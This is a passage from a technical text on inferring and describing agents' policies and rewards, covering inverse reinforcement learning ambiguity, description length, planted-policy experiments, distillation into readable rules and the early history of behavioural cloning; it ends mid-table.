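An analyst who knows the policy can write down every reward that fits it, given an assumption about how the agent chooses. Many methods assume that the agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value, which combines the immediate reward with the rewards likely to follow. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) proves that, under this assumption, the logarithm of the policy is always one of the rewards that fit. For the clinician, testing after a normal score would earn log 0.10 = −2.30 and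 not testing would earn log 0.90 = −0.11. Taking exponentials gives back 10% and 90%. This reward uses the same two fitted numbers as the clone and adds no information about the clinician.

All the other rewards that fit come from one formula, which *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives for policies that may change over time. Without the time index, it is

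r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + ν(s) − γ E[ν(s′)],

where s′ is the next state, γ discounts later rewards, E is the average over possible next states, and ν can be any function of the state. Each step adds ν for the current state and subtracts the discounted ν of the next state, which the next step then adds back. Over a whole sequence only the first addition survives, and the agent's actions can't affect it. An analyst could therefore choose ν to make an impaired score look like something the clinician hopes for, or something the clinician dreads, and predict exactly the same tests.

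More data from the same clinic would not help. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits Magnac and Thesmar with proving in 2002 that ν is essentially the only source of ambiguity, provided the analyst knows how actions change the state and how much the agent discounts the future. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the result to more general states and actions, and add that the reward is also arbitrary in situations that never arise. Restricting the form of the reward can help. If the reward depends only on the state, the data can sometimes determine it up to a constant, depending on how actions move the agent between states.

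Ng and Russell studied agents that always choose an optimal action, which leaves even more freedom in the choice of reward. Optimality requires only that the chosen action lead to at least as much future reward as any other, so the reward only has to satisfy a list of inequalities. The sum of any two rewards that satisfy them also satisfies them. To choose among the solutions, Ng and Russell prefer rewards that separate the best action clearly from the next best, and they penalise large rewards. As The Gradient explains, the penalty favours rewards that are zero in all but a few states. So when this method returns a short reward, that is partly because the method favours short ones. The agent may be pursuing something more complicated that leads to the same actions.

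### When the planner is unknown too

So far the analyst has known how the agent turns rewards into actions. People are not optimal planners, and their mistakes follow patterns, so an analyst of human behaviour has to infer the planner (how a person turns rewards into actions) as well as the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that without assumptions about the planner, behaviour puts no constraint on the reward. For any deterministic policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and always return the same policy.

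The natural reply is that such a planner is contrived and that one should prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore measure the simplicity of a planner and reward together by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair. They then look at three pairs that nobody would accept as an account of a person:

- a planner that always returns the person's policy, with a reward of zero
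- a planner that takes whichever action earns most immediately, with a reward of 1 for what the person does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that takes whichever action earns least immediately, with a reward of −1 for what the person does and 0 for anything else.

Each of the three contrived pairs is the policy plus a few short instructions. Any pair that fits the behaviour, however sensible, produces the policy when its planner is run on its reward. So no pair can be much shorter than the policy, and the three contrived pairs are close to the minimum length.

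Simplicity is also not enough to distinguish a reward from its opposite. A clinician who wants to find disease and plans well makes the same choices as one who wants to miss disease but always picks the worst option for missing it. Their descriptions differ by only two minus signs, so they are almost equally simple.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the accounts of people that we would accept are more complex than the contrived ones. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to specify how strong that effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and change their minds when somebody argues with them. The argument is suggestive but qualitative, and Armstrong and Mindermann present its conclusion as a conjecture.

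They propose adding normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people want or how they reason that can't be learned from observing behaviour. Many researchers assume that the agent plans well. This rules out the possibility that the clinician wants to miss disease, but it doesn't rule out a reward of 1 for doing whatever the clinician does, since following the policy earns the maximum at every step. That reward only restates the cloned policy, so it is no better at predicting what a cheaper test would change. A reward based on missed diagnoses and prices could predict this, but the analyst chose those terms, and the old records can't confirm that the clinician reasons that way.

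The proof also implies that if a policy can be any program, a description that uses a reward can be at most a few instructions shorter than the shortest policy, because "run this planner on this reward" is itself a way of writing a policy. A reward can give a much shorter description only when the analyst restricts policies to a particular form, such as a table or a tree, as is the case for readable clones.

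### Policies against goals on a grid

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares the two kinds of description on the same behaviour. A triangle moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The first description, which the paper calls a device, is a table of what the triangle does given its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. With four moves and six kinds of cell, the table has 24 entries. The second, which the paper calls an agent, is that the triangle usually takes a shortest route towards a particular balloon.

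The table's entries add to its description length through poor early predictions. The first time a combination of last move and cell occurs, the table gives each of the four moves a probability of 1/4. If the triangle then makes the same move k times in a row in that combination, the probability that it will make that move again rises to (k + 1)/(k + 4). The goal description averages over the four balloons and over how often the triangle strays from the best route. The results, converted from nats to bits, were as follows.

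| Movement of the triangle | Table of reactions | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 26.0 | 54.1 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 29.0 | 65.7 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 120.5 | 103.9 |
| Heads for one balloon, then another (goal fixed) | 93.0 | 132.9 |
| Heads for one balloon, then another (goal may change) | 93.0 | 43.7 |
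| Moves at random for 100 steps | 204.3 | 207.9 |

When an agent runs in circles, its policy is a much shorter description of the behaviour than a goal is. Encoding the 25 moves as random choices would take 50 bits, and describing them by a goal takes even more. When the agent goes straight to a balloon, the goal is shorter by about 10 bits, which makes it nearly a thousand times more probable than the policy if the two were equally likely beforehand.

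That second result depends on what the reader already knows. The goal description assumes the reader has the map and the solution to every route, and that there are only four possible goals. If the sender also had to describe the map, using one bit per cell to mark the walls, ten cells would cancel the whole advantage. Those bits shouldn't count if the reader already knows the map, just as a London taxi driver doesn't need a street plan to understand "go to Euston".

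The two rows for the triangle that changes its goal use the same movements. The table of reactions is 40 bits shorter than the goal description if the goal must stay fixed, but 49 bits longer if the goal may change along the way.

Orseau and colleagues also discuss the network that chose moves for AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. The network can play at a high level without searching ahead, so it is purely reactive, but describing it as a mapping would mean listing a great many weights. "It wants to win at Go" is far shorter. That description conveys the network's purpose, but it also fits most beginners and leaves out nearly everything that distinguishes the network's play. Someone using it to predict the next move would already have to be a strong Go player. A thermostat, by contrast, is about as easy to describe as a mapping ("it starts heating when the temperature is too low")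 as it is by its goal ("it tries to keep the temperature at the set level").

### Short to state, long to work out

A policy can be short as a program and still need an enormous table or network. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Feng and Zhong, 2023) constructs decision problems that show this. In one, the agent sees a logical formula with n yes-or-no variables. It can give up at once for a reward of 0.5, or set the variables one at a time and earn 1 if the finished assignment makes the formula true. Small, shallow circuits can compute both the reward, which only requires checking an assignment, and the effect of each action, which changes one variable. But the best first action is to give up exactly when no assignment works, and deciding whether one does is NP-complete. Under standard conjectures, no network with a fixed number of layers and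 a reasonable width can represent the best policy for large n.

A few lines of code can still express this policy, which is to try every assignment and give up if none works. With 50 variables, that means trying up to about 10¹⁵ assignments. The policy is short if we count only the length of the program, as Armstrong and Mindermann do, but very long if it must be written in a form that gives answers quickly.

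Feng and Zhong's result is evidence that rewards are succinct, but it concerns optimal policies. Someone who decides within ten seconds whether to give up on a formula must be using a quick method, perhaps giving up on any formula that looks long. That rule is easy to write down and would predict the person's choices better than the reward and a perfect planner. The theorem also gives no reason to think that policies are usually longer to describe than rewards. A clinician who orders a test for every patient has a one-line policy, however complicated the disease and whatever the reasons for the habit.

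In a second class of problems, the agent chooses which gate of a logic circuit to evaluate next, and earns a reward when the circuit's output is 1. The reward, the effects of actions and the best policy are all simple to represent, but the expected future reward is not, because knowing it amounts to knowing the output in advance. An agent can therefore act perfectly even if nothing in its policy indicates how much reward it will earn. Feng and Zhong expect the gap between rewards and policies to widen under partial observability, because the best policy may then depend on the whole history.

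### The choice of vocabulary

The two-number policy for the clinic took 67.2 bits because sender and receiver had already agreed that it would depend on the score. If the record had twenty features, naming the right one would take another 4.3 bits. If the record gave raw scores from 0 to 30, the sender would also need about 5 bits to say where "impaired" begins. Using the word "impaired" makes the policy look simpler because someone had already chosen that cutoff.

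In theory, changing the language changes every description's length by no more than a fixed amount, which is the length of the instructions for translating one language into the other. Armstrong and Mindermann note that this amount can be arbitrarily large. It may not matter for a stock exchange's records, which contain millions of decisions, but when the whole message is 67 bits long, several hundred bits of translation instructions could reverse any ranking.

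In inverse decision modelling, which Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar proposed in 2021, the analyst explicitly chooses the terms in which to describe behaviour. The analyst starts with a planner whose adjustable parameters determine its behaviour. The analyst fixes some parameters, for example to what a good clinician ought to care about, then looks for values of the rest that bring the planner's behaviour as close as possible to the observed behaviour, and reports those values as the description. The parameters might measure how flexible the agent's decisions are, how well it tolerates surprise or how optimistic its beliefs are.

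Geometrically, this projects the observed behaviour onto a surface the analyst chose, and the description gives the coordinates of the nearest point. Behavioural cloning and inverse reinforcement learning are both projections of this kind, with different coordinates. The projection loses anything about the behaviour that the surface can't represent. When the analyst projects the clinic's record onto policies with a single probability, a clinician who tests by score and one who tests 36% of patients by lottery are represented by the same point.

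Even when the projection loses no information, its coordinates may not describe anything in the agent. Suppose the log-odds of ordering a test equal k(b − c), where b is how probable the clinician thinks disease is, c is the cost of a test as a fraction of the value of finding the disease, and k is how sharply the clinician responds to b − c. One analyst assumes the clinician correctly believes that the probability of disease is 5% after a normal score and 40% after an impaired one. The fit then gives c = 0.28 and k = 9.4. Another analyst fixes c at 0.5 and k at 5, fits the beliefs to the same behaviour, and gets 6% and 72%. In this account, the clinician greatly overestimates the probability of disease after an impaired score.

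Both models have two fitted numbers, reproduce the 10% and 75% exactly and take 67.2 bits. The first describes a clinician who has sound beliefs and finds tests fairly cheap, and the second describes one who overestimates the chance of disease and finds tests expensive. Asking the clinician how likely disease is would help to tell the models apart, as would reducing the cost of the test, c. If c fell by 0.1, the first model predicts that the clinician would test after 22% of normal scores, and the second predicts 15%.

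Description length is also a poor guide to whether somebody can understand a policy. "Give up if no assignment satisfies the formula" is short and clear, but it fails Lipton's standard of simulatability because nobody could work out in reasonable time what the agent will do with a long formula. A longer description can be easier to understand. Noting the range of patients covered by each leaf of a decision tree doesn't improve the clone's predictions, but it shows a reader which of them are guesses.

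## Experiments in which the agent's true policy is known

In the clinic example, the analyst had only the record, so they could not check the two numbers against the clinician's real policy. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the agent's policy themselves. They let the agent act, give a reconstruction method only the resulting record, and compare the reconstructed policy with the one they chose.

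Researchers who know the planted policy also know the entropy of its choices, so they can work out how much of a clone's loss is divergence from that policy. They can also change one input and see whether the clone and the planted policy respond alike. But planted policies are simple, usually a formula with a few parameters or a page of code, so success with them doesn't show that a method can describe a person.

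### A simulated doctor with mistaken beliefs

Hüyük and colleagues designed a method called INTERPOLE for agents whose choices depend on the past. In place of a recurrent network's hidden state it uses a belief, which is the probability the decision-maker gives to each of a few named conditions, such as healthy and diseased. After an action a and a result z, the belief in condition s′ becomes

b′(s′) ∝ O(z | a, s′) Σₛ b(s) T(s′ | s, a),

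where T is how likely the decision-maker thinks one condition is to turn into another, O is how likely they think each result is in each condition, and ∝ means that the beliefs are rescaled to add up to one. This is Bayes' rule applied to the decision-maker's own opinions, which may be wrong.

The belief then determines the action. Each action has a mean vector μₐ, which is a point in the same space as the beliefs, and

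π(a | b) ∝ exp(−η ‖b − μₐ‖²).

The most likely action is the one whose point is nearest to the current belief, and η sets how sharply the probabilities change with distance. Suppose a doctor can either keep testing or declare the patient healthy. If the point for testing is at a 0.5 probability of health and the point for declaring health is at 1.3 (points may lie outside the range of possible beliefs), the boundary is halfway between them, at 0.9. With η = 10, the doctor declares the patient healthy 83% of the time when 95% confident, and less than 1% of the time when 75% confident. A reader can summarise the policy as "stop testing at about 90% confidence".

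The fitting procedure estimates the beliefs and the mean vectors together by finding values that make both the recorded actions and the recorded test results probable.

In the simulations, a doctor tests a patient repeatedly and can stop at any time to give a diagnosis. The test misses 40% of diseased patients and wrongly flags 40% of healthy ones. In one version the doctor is biased and believes the test misses only 20%. Starting from even odds, this doctor's confidence that the patient is healthy rises to 75% after one negative result and to 90% after two. A doctor who knew the real error rates would be only 69% confident after two.

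From 1,000 simulated cases, INTERPOLE correctly estimated the biased doctor's threshold for stopping at about 90%. A rival method first estimated the test's real error rates from the results, then fitted the doctor's decisions to the beliefs those rates imply. It put the threshold at about 70%. Both models predict that the doctor will usually stop after two negative results, but the rival model describes a doctor who accepts weak evidence, while the simulated doctor demands strong evidence and overrates the test.

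Mixed test results can distinguish the two accounts. After a negative result followed by a positive one, someone with the correct error rates is back to 50% confidence that the patient is healthy, but the biased doctor is 60% confident. After two negatives and a positive, the figures are 60% and 82%. The rival's model is therefore wrong on some sequences, which may explain why its errors in stopping time were larger on average.

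Hüyük and colleagues also measured policy mismatch, the divergence from the doctor's action probabilities to the model's, summed over the decisions in a case. The table gives it in thousandths.

| Method | Mismatch, unbiased doctor | Mismatch, biased doctor | Stopping-time error, biased doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTERPOLE | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.14 |
| Recurrent clone | 6.7 | 191.8 | 2.22 |
| Real error rates first, then decisions | 47.9 | 125.4 | 3.80 |
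| Reward inferred together with error rates | 2.1 | 62.8 | 3.12 |

For the biased doctor, the recurrent clone's mismatch is about a hundred times INTERPOLE's, although their errors in stopping time are almost the same. In absolute terms, the clone is only moderately wrong. Its mismatch is about what would build up over ten decisions if it assigned a 40% probability to an action that the doctor takes half the time.

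The test favours INTERPOLE because the simulated doctor updates beliefs and chooses actions by the equations that INTERPOLE fits. Hüyük and colleagues also gave it the correct values of T, η and the doctor's starting belief. They fixed the starting belief because, during training, different combinations of starting belief and error rate had explained the same behaviour, as different combinations of beliefs and costs could in the clinic example. The simulation shows that a readable model can recover a biased belief from actions, but only with some of the doctor's other parameters already known. Hüyük and colleagues also fitted the model to real patients' records, but there they had no true beliefs to compare the results with.

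### Accurate predictions that hardly depend on the cause

The recurrent clone's probabilities were inaccurate. In *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, Xie (2026) tested whether a clone with accurate probabilities also depends on the same information as the agent. Researchers often investigate what information an agent uses by ablation, which means removing or replacing one of the model's inputs and measuring how much worse it predicts. If a person's clone predicts nearly as well without the rewards, researchers may infer that the person paid little attention to them, but this assumes that the clone and the person depend on the same information.

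Xie's simulated participants choose 200 times among four options whose average payoffs drift. Each participant keeps an estimate Q of every option's value. After choosing an option and receiving reward r, the participant changes that option's estimate to Q + α(r − Q), where α is the participant's learning rate. A weight w determines how much the choice depends on these estimates and how much on a tendency to repeat, or to avoid, the previous choice. Participants take the option with the highest combined score 90% of the time and otherwise choose at random from all four, so they choose the highest-scoring option with probability 92.5% and each of the others with probability 2.5%.

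For each of seven values of w, Xie trained clones on 1,000 participants and tested them on the last 50 choices of 250 others. The clones were a GRU (a type of recurrent network), a Transformer (the architecture behind most language models) and a 70-billion-parameter version of the language model LLaMA, fine-tuned on the choices. In the ablation, each test participant keeps their own choices but receives another participant's sequence of rewards. Xie applied the same replacement to the true policy to find how much the predictions should change.

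With w = 1, choices depend only on rewards. The results for this case are below, in nats per choice except in the last column.

| Predictor | Loss with real rewards | Increase with replaced rewards | Response error |
|---|---|---|---|
| True policy | 0.356 | 2.067 | 0 |
| LLaMA | 0.392 | 0.194 | 0.539 |
| GRU | 0.412 | 0.458 | 0.501 |
| Transformer | 0.463 | 0.084 | 0.592 |

LLaMA is an excellent clone by the usual measure, since its average divergence from the true policy is about 0.04 nats per choice. When someone else's rewards replace the real ones, the true policy favours the wrong option in about two trials out of three and its loss rises nearly sevenfold, whereas LLaMA's loss rises by about half, from 0.392 to 0.586. The participants responded only to rewards, but an analyst who had only LLaMA would see a small effect and might conclude that rewards influenced them little.

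LLaMA can predict this well because past choices carry information about past rewards. A participant who has picked the same option five times in a row has probably been earning well from it. When Xie trained LLaMA on choices alone, its loss was 0.475, compared with 1.386 for guessing at random. This resembles the copycat problem, but here the reliance on past choices barely affects the predictions until somebody changes the rewards.

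To calculate the response error in the table for each choice, Xie takes the change in each option's probability under the clone, subtracts the change under the true policy, and halves the sum of the absolute differences. A clone whose probabilities didn't change after the replacement would have a response error of about 0.57, because the replacement changes the true policy's most probable option in roughly 64% of trials and moves 0.9 of the probability each time. LLaMA's error is only slightly lower than that, and the Transformer's is slightly higher.

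A much simpler model responded more faithfully. It updates values as the participants do, but uses a single learning rate and a single measure of how sharply choices follow value for everyone. Its loss was the highest of the fitted models, at 0.556, but its response error was the lowest of the four clones, at 0.407. Xie points out that the low response error may be partly due to the model's resemblance to the planted policy.

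The simple model lost that advantage in another task, where participants search a five-by-five grid in which neighbouring squares give similar rewards. Choices again depended on rewards, and LLaMA predicted better than the simple model (1.946 against 2.182 nats) and had a lower response error (0.368 against 0.487). Unlike the participants, the simple model cannot generalise from one square to its neighbours. LLaMA still underreacted. Replacing the rewards raised its loss by 0.715 nats, compared with 1.504 for the true policy and only 0.015 for the Transformer. Simplicity therefore doesn't guarantee a faithful response, since the simple model did well when its form was close to the agent's but badly when it left out something the agent used.

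The change in loss also depends on how the rewards are ablated. In a separate set of simulated participants, giving everyone a constant reward of 50 raised the true policy's loss by 1.043 nats, about half the increase from using another participant's rewards. Deleting the rewards raised the Transformer's loss by 0.257 nats even at w = 0, where the planted policy ignores rewards. So an ablation can also suggest that an agent depends on an input it never used.

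Xie also fitted the correct formula to each participant's first 150 choices. The fitted formula's responses stayed close to the true policy's, but for between 85% and 97% of participants, depending on w, several sets of parameters fitted the choices exactly equally well. A model of the right form can therefore predict responses accurately even when its individual parameters are unreliable.

A single counterexample like this is enough to refute the inference from "the clone barely needs this input" to "the agent barely used it". But these results don't show that people's clones must fail in the same way. Xie fine-tuned LLaMA only once for each condition, and the replacement test keeps the recorded choices fixed, whereas live participants with different rewards would have chosen differently. Analysts can also use this kind of experiment to check their own ablations, by simulating agents that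 depend on the input, cloning them with the same method, and seeing whether the ablation detects the dependence.

### Recovering programs

Xie's agents had formulas as policies. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, planted short programs and tried to recover them as programs. Their method, ROTE, shows a language model a record of behaviour and asks it for Python programs that could have produced it. In the main experiments it collects 30 candidates and weights them by Bayes' rule:

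p(program | record) ∝ p(record | program) × p(program).

Each program names one action at every step. ROTE gives that action a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε equally among the others, so that a single wrong prediction doesn't rule a program out. With six actions and ε = 0.1, a correct prediction multiplies a program's weight by 45 times as much as a wrong one. A program that is right on 18 steps out of 20 outweighs one that is right on 16 by about 2,000 to 1. The prior, p(program), is the probability that the language model gave to the program's text. Its logarithm decreases with every word or symbol, so the weighting is a version of the two-part message, with the language model supplying the vocabulary. ROTE then runs the programs and predicts the action with the greatest total weight.

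The ten planted behaviours take place on a small grid with walls and coloured blocks. Five are patrols with simple movement rules: left and right, up and down, in an L shape, along a snaking path, and clockwise around the outer wall. In a sixth, the agent follows the wall anticlockwise, and in a seventh it walks repeatedly from a green block to a blue one to a purple one. In the remaining three, the agent plans its route: it visits the four corners while avoiding coloured blocks, carries a green block to a corner, or takes a blue block to another blue block.

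Jha and colleagues recorded 100 runs of 50 steps for each behaviour. They trained a recurrent clone on 900 of the 1,000 runs and tested it on the rest. They gave ROTE only the beginning of the run it had to predict. ROTE was significantly more accurate than the clone at predicting both the next action and about ten actions ahead. In its best configuration, it got 52% right on the longer predictions. It was also more accurate than the clone when it reused its programs on a new map without revising them. A program with the rule "turn when you reach a wall" applies to any map, whereas the clone has to learn what counts as a wall from examples.

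However, the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of programs. The clone received images of the grid, while ROTE's programs could look up the coordinates of walls, blocks and agents by name. The language model had presumably also been trained on a lot of code for grid games. A clone given the same coordinates might have done better.

In the human test, ten people acted out their own interpretations of the ten behaviours without seeing the code. Another 25 people watched the first 20 steps of a run and predicted the next five. ROTE again beat the clone, and its accuracy was similar to that of the human predictors. It did better than people on repetitive patterns such as the L shape and worse on goals such as carrying blocks to a corner. Matching people was not a very high standard, since ROTE's best accuracy when predicting several steps ahead was 33%, and guessing at random among the six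 actions would give 17%.

Jha and colleagues scored only the predicted actions, though they could also have compared the recovered programs with the planted ones line by line. In one recovered program they print, the agent interacts with a block if it is standing on one with nothing in hand, and otherwise picks a legal move at random. None of the ten planted behaviours moves at random, which suggests that the recovered and planted programs can differ considerably. In another example, the language model describes a patrolling agent as exploring without any strategy. These are single outputs and may have received little weight in the vote, but a reader would need to know the weights before treating any one program as the explanation.

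The researchers also varied how strictly the programs had to follow a fixed format of internal states and transitions. The strict format did not reduce accuracy on the planted behaviours, which already have that form. But it significantly reduced accuracy in a simulated household where the agents were language models doing chores, because the policy class was misspecified for those agents. An experiment limited to the planted behaviours would not have revealed this problem.

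### Decision trees for hand-written controllers

*Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2020) uses two known policies that control cars in a traffic simulator by choosing among five levels of acceleration. The first is a decision tree with 39 leaves that uses six features, such as the car's speed and its distance to the next junction. The second keeps some of the same logic but considers more cars and adjusts acceleration in proportion to an error signal, which no finite tree can reproduce exactly.

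The method uses observations of the traffic, without querying the controllers, and must also identify which features matter. Bewley and colleagues specified eight basic operations, such as "find the next car ahead" and "subtract two speeds", and combined them into 308 candidate features that included the correct six. They grew a large tree on 125,000 recorded decisions and pruned it in stages.

Even the smallest trees tested predicted more than 90% of decisions for both controllers, and the next smallest predicted more than 95%. For the controller that isn't itself a tree, accuracy levelled off at about 97.5% however large the fitted tree grew. The remaining error is due to misspecification, which an analyst with only a record of the agent's behaviour could not have distinguished from randomness in the agent. Supplying the six correct features in advance improved accuracy by less than 0.25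 percentage points for all but the most heavily pruned trees.

The choice of features mattered much more when the correct ones were missing. Bewley and colleagues also fitted a tree to the positions, speeds and headings of nearby cars, a plausible description of traffic that omits junctions. This tree predicted less accurately, and when it controlled the cars, it crashed or brought traffic to a halt far more often. Trees fitted only to records from the smallest track also failed on other layouts, probably because that track didn't produce enough different arrangements of cars. Trees fitted to the largest track transferred well.

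Pruning hardly affected driving. Trees of intermediate size failed less often than the largest ones, perhaps because they changed acceleration less often. As with ROTE, the published scores measure behaviour and don't show whether a pruned tree tests the same conditions as the planted one. A reader would want to know that before using the tree as an explanation.

### Extracting readable policies from trained networks

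A trained network is a harder case because nobody can read its policy. The policy is known only in the sense that researchers can give the network any state and see what it does. Engineers use these responses to replace the network with a small model that behaves similarly, a process called distillation.

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) introduced VIPER, a well-known early method that builds on an older procedure called DAgger (dataset aggregation). According to *MAVIPER* (2022), which extends VIPER to several agents, the method runs the current decision tree, records the states it reaches, and queries the network for the action it would have taken in each. It adds the answers to the data from earlier rounds, fits a new tree, and repeats. At the end it keeps the best tree from all the rounds. The queries provide training data for the states that the tree's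 own mistakes lead to, which are often missing from the network's demonstrations.

VIPER also weights each state by

V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the future reward the network can expect from state s, and Q(s, a) is the future reward if it first takes action a. The weight is therefore the cost of the worst possible mistake. This lets a small tree concentrate on the states where mistakes are expensive. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are much smaller than DAgger's, but that still better compromises between size and performance exist.

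This weighting can make the tree a poor description of an agent's typical behaviour. Suppose a trading network faces 95 quiet moments, in which a wrong order loses 1 cent, and 5 price jumps, in which it loses 1 dollar. The quiet moments have a total weight of 0.95 and the jumps a total weight of 5, so a tree too small to cover both will describe the network's behaviour during the jumps and misdescribe most of what it does.

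Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, make this trade-off explicit and avoid repeated queries. They collect one set of demonstrations in which the expert also reports its estimate of Q for every available action. From these estimates they compute each action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the expert's average choice in that state. They then fit a linear policy, which scores each action by a weighted sum of the features. The objective combines the policy's expected advantage with a penalty for departing from the expert's action probabilities, and the analyst sets the penalty's weight.

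One test of the method used a pendulum with 100 numbered actions, in which several numbers apply the same force. A clone trained to match the numbers must learn distinctions that don't affect the pendulum's motion. Adding the advantage raised the average reward and made it less variable. In another standard task, in which a car must build up momentum to leave a valley, small errors matter less, so ordinary cloning was enough.

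Dispoto and colleagues also trained an expert to trade using data about the orders waiting in a market. The expert consisted of large collections of decision trees, and most of its inputs scored as important on a standard measure of feature importance. The linear policy was much clearer. It bought when the volume of buy orders at the best price exceeded the volume of sell orders, and sold when the reverse was true. In a simulation without transaction costs, it made a reasonable profit compared with the expert.

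That rule is plausible and easy to understand, but profit is weak evidence that the expert follows it. Since the expert was available, a direct test would have been to swap the two volumes in its input, change nothing else, and count how often it switched from buying to selling. Xie's results suggest that this test could give a different result from comparing predictions or profits.

*ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) uses queries more extensively. Its method runs the network, groups the states it visits into clusters, and adds random noise to the cluster centres to create new states nearby. It queries the network for its action in each new state and fits a tree to the results. Each test in the tree compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold, so one test can follow a slanted boundary that an ordinary tree would need many steps to approximate. Each leaf contains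 a linear formula for the action, and the method merges neighbouring leaves whose formulas are nearly interchangeable. It then runs the resulting rules, queries the network in the states they reach, and refits the rules where their actions differ from the network's.

For the car in the valley, ORCAID reduced the network to two rules that together performed as well as the network. One rule sets the acceleration to 0.8x + 0.4 and the other to 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9, where x is the scaled position and v is the scaled velocity. Three linear conditions determine which rule applies. A reader can calculate the network's approximate action from these rules by hand, but seeing why the car gets out of the valley takes more thought.

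Across nine control tasks, ORCAID's rules earned about as much reward as the best competing method, or more, and usually needed fewer numbers. Its closest competitor, Cubist, also uses rules with linear formulas. Cubist did slightly better in the most complex task, but the difference was within the margin of error. The researchers measured both fidelity and performance, and found that the models with the smallest errors in individual actions did not always earn the most reward, because small deviations can accumulate.

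Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also used the rules to look for weaknesses in the networks. They mirrored a rule, for example by exchanging left and right, and let it override the network in the corresponding states. In a simulated swimmer, 61% of these changes increased the network's reward, by up to 4.2%, but none did in a simulated arm that reaches towards targets. These results don't establish that the rules describe the network correctly, because a mirrored rule might improve the network's behaviour by luck. The researchers assessed readability using parameter counts and ratings by language models, and left a survey of people for later.

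### What queries add to a record

Querying an agent's policy shows what the agent would do even in states it never visited. Queries can also separate the effects of inputs that always occur together. For example, an analyst with access to the driving network of de Haan and colleagues could show it the same road with the brake light on and off. Those two queries would show whether the light affects the network's output, which no number of ordinary demonstrations would reveal.

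Queries also save data. Estimating a probability of 10% to within about one percentage point from a record takes some 900 visits to the same state, whereas a network that outputs probabilities gives the figure in one query. The analyst can label as many states as computing resources allow, so sampling error becomes small and most of the remaining error comes from misspecification.

The analyst is responsible for part of that misspecification, because the best-fitting small tree depends on which states the analyst queries. If half of the queries concern situations that never occur, the tree will use some of its few tests on them. ORCAID limits this by querying states close to those the network visits. An analyst who wants to predict the network's behaviour after an unusual event would need to choose different states, and should report how they were chosen.

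Most agents that people want to describe can't answer such queries. A clinician could respond to a few dozen invented cases, but not to the hundreds of thousands of states that a distillation method may use. The answers would also show what the clinician expects to do, which may differ from what the clinician does in a busy clinic. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues acknowledge that, without queries, rules fitted by their method may diverge from the original policy once the rules are used to choose actions.

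## Recorded flights: clones that can be run and read

Nobody knows the rules that pilots follow, so researchers can check a clone of a pilot only by having it fly the simulator that the pilot flew and, if it is a decision tree, by reading it. The first researchers to use behavioural cloning did both, because they wanted to understand skilled operators as well as automate their work.

### Skills that operators struggle to describe

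Sammut (1996), in *Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning*, names a 1990 study by Michie, Bain and Hayes-Michie as the first demonstration of behavioural cloning. Its task was pole balancing, in which an operator pushes a cart left or right to keep a hinged pole upright. But Šuc and Bratko (1999), in *Modelling of control skill by qualitative constraints*, think Donaldson probably tried the method first, in 1964. They credit the name to Michie, whereas Osa and colleagues credit it to Bain and Sammut.

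Sammut is interested in skills that people exercise too quickly for conscious thought. Operators can demonstrate these skills but not explain them, so the plan was to learn readable rules from the demonstrations. The rules might reveal something about the skill and help train other people.

*Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill* (Bratko, 1997) describes how hard it is to write such rules by introspection. Eight students had up to 150 attempts each at balancing a simulated pole while moving the cart to the middle of a track. They saw only four bars on a screen and didn't know what they were controlling. Two students who had succeeded at least once then tried to write their skill as a computer program. After about a week, none of their programs could complete the task, although a one-line formula from control theory can. They said some of their decisions were reflexes. They had also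 relied on how long a variable had been moving in one direction, which their programs couldn't take into account.

People may be able to explain more when they have examples in front of them. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes an experiment by Shiraz in which people wrote rules for an autopilot. Whenever the autopilot went wrong, they stopped it and pointed out how the instrument readings differed from those in an earlier case. They produced working rules for most of the flight this way, but some found it easier to take over and demonstrate the hardest parts, especially landing.

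### Learning to fly

In 1992, Sammut, Hurst, Kedzier and Michie applied behavioural cloning to a flight simulator. Three people each flew the same route 30 times. They took off and climbed to 2,000 feet, levelled out, turned right, turned left to head back, lined up with the runway, descended and landed. Whenever a pilot changed a control, the simulator saved the aircraft's state and the control settings. Each flight produced up to 1,000 of these events, for a total of about 90,000.

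Bain and Sammut explain that the researchers paired each recorded action with the state of the aircraft some time earlier, because people take at least a second to react to a sudden event. The delay was an estimate, because nobody can tell from the record exactly what a pilot was responding to, and pilots often prepare an action before the event that calls for it.

The researchers also built a separate clone for each pilot, since one pilot may hold altitude by adjusting the throttle and another by tilting the nose up and down. They divided every flight into seven stages and fitted four decision trees per stage, so each clone had 28 trees. The four trees controlled the elevator (which tilts the nose), the rollers (which bank the aircraft), the thrust and the flaps. A hand-written program switched from each stage to the next, so the trees don't show how pilots decide when to switch.

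To make the trees readable, the researchers cut away more and more branches and tested the result in the simulator. They stopped when the clone could no longer control the aircraft properly and kept the smallest tree that could. One pilot's elevator tree for take-off had three leaves:

| Angle of nose above horizon | Airspeed | Elevator |
|---|---|---|
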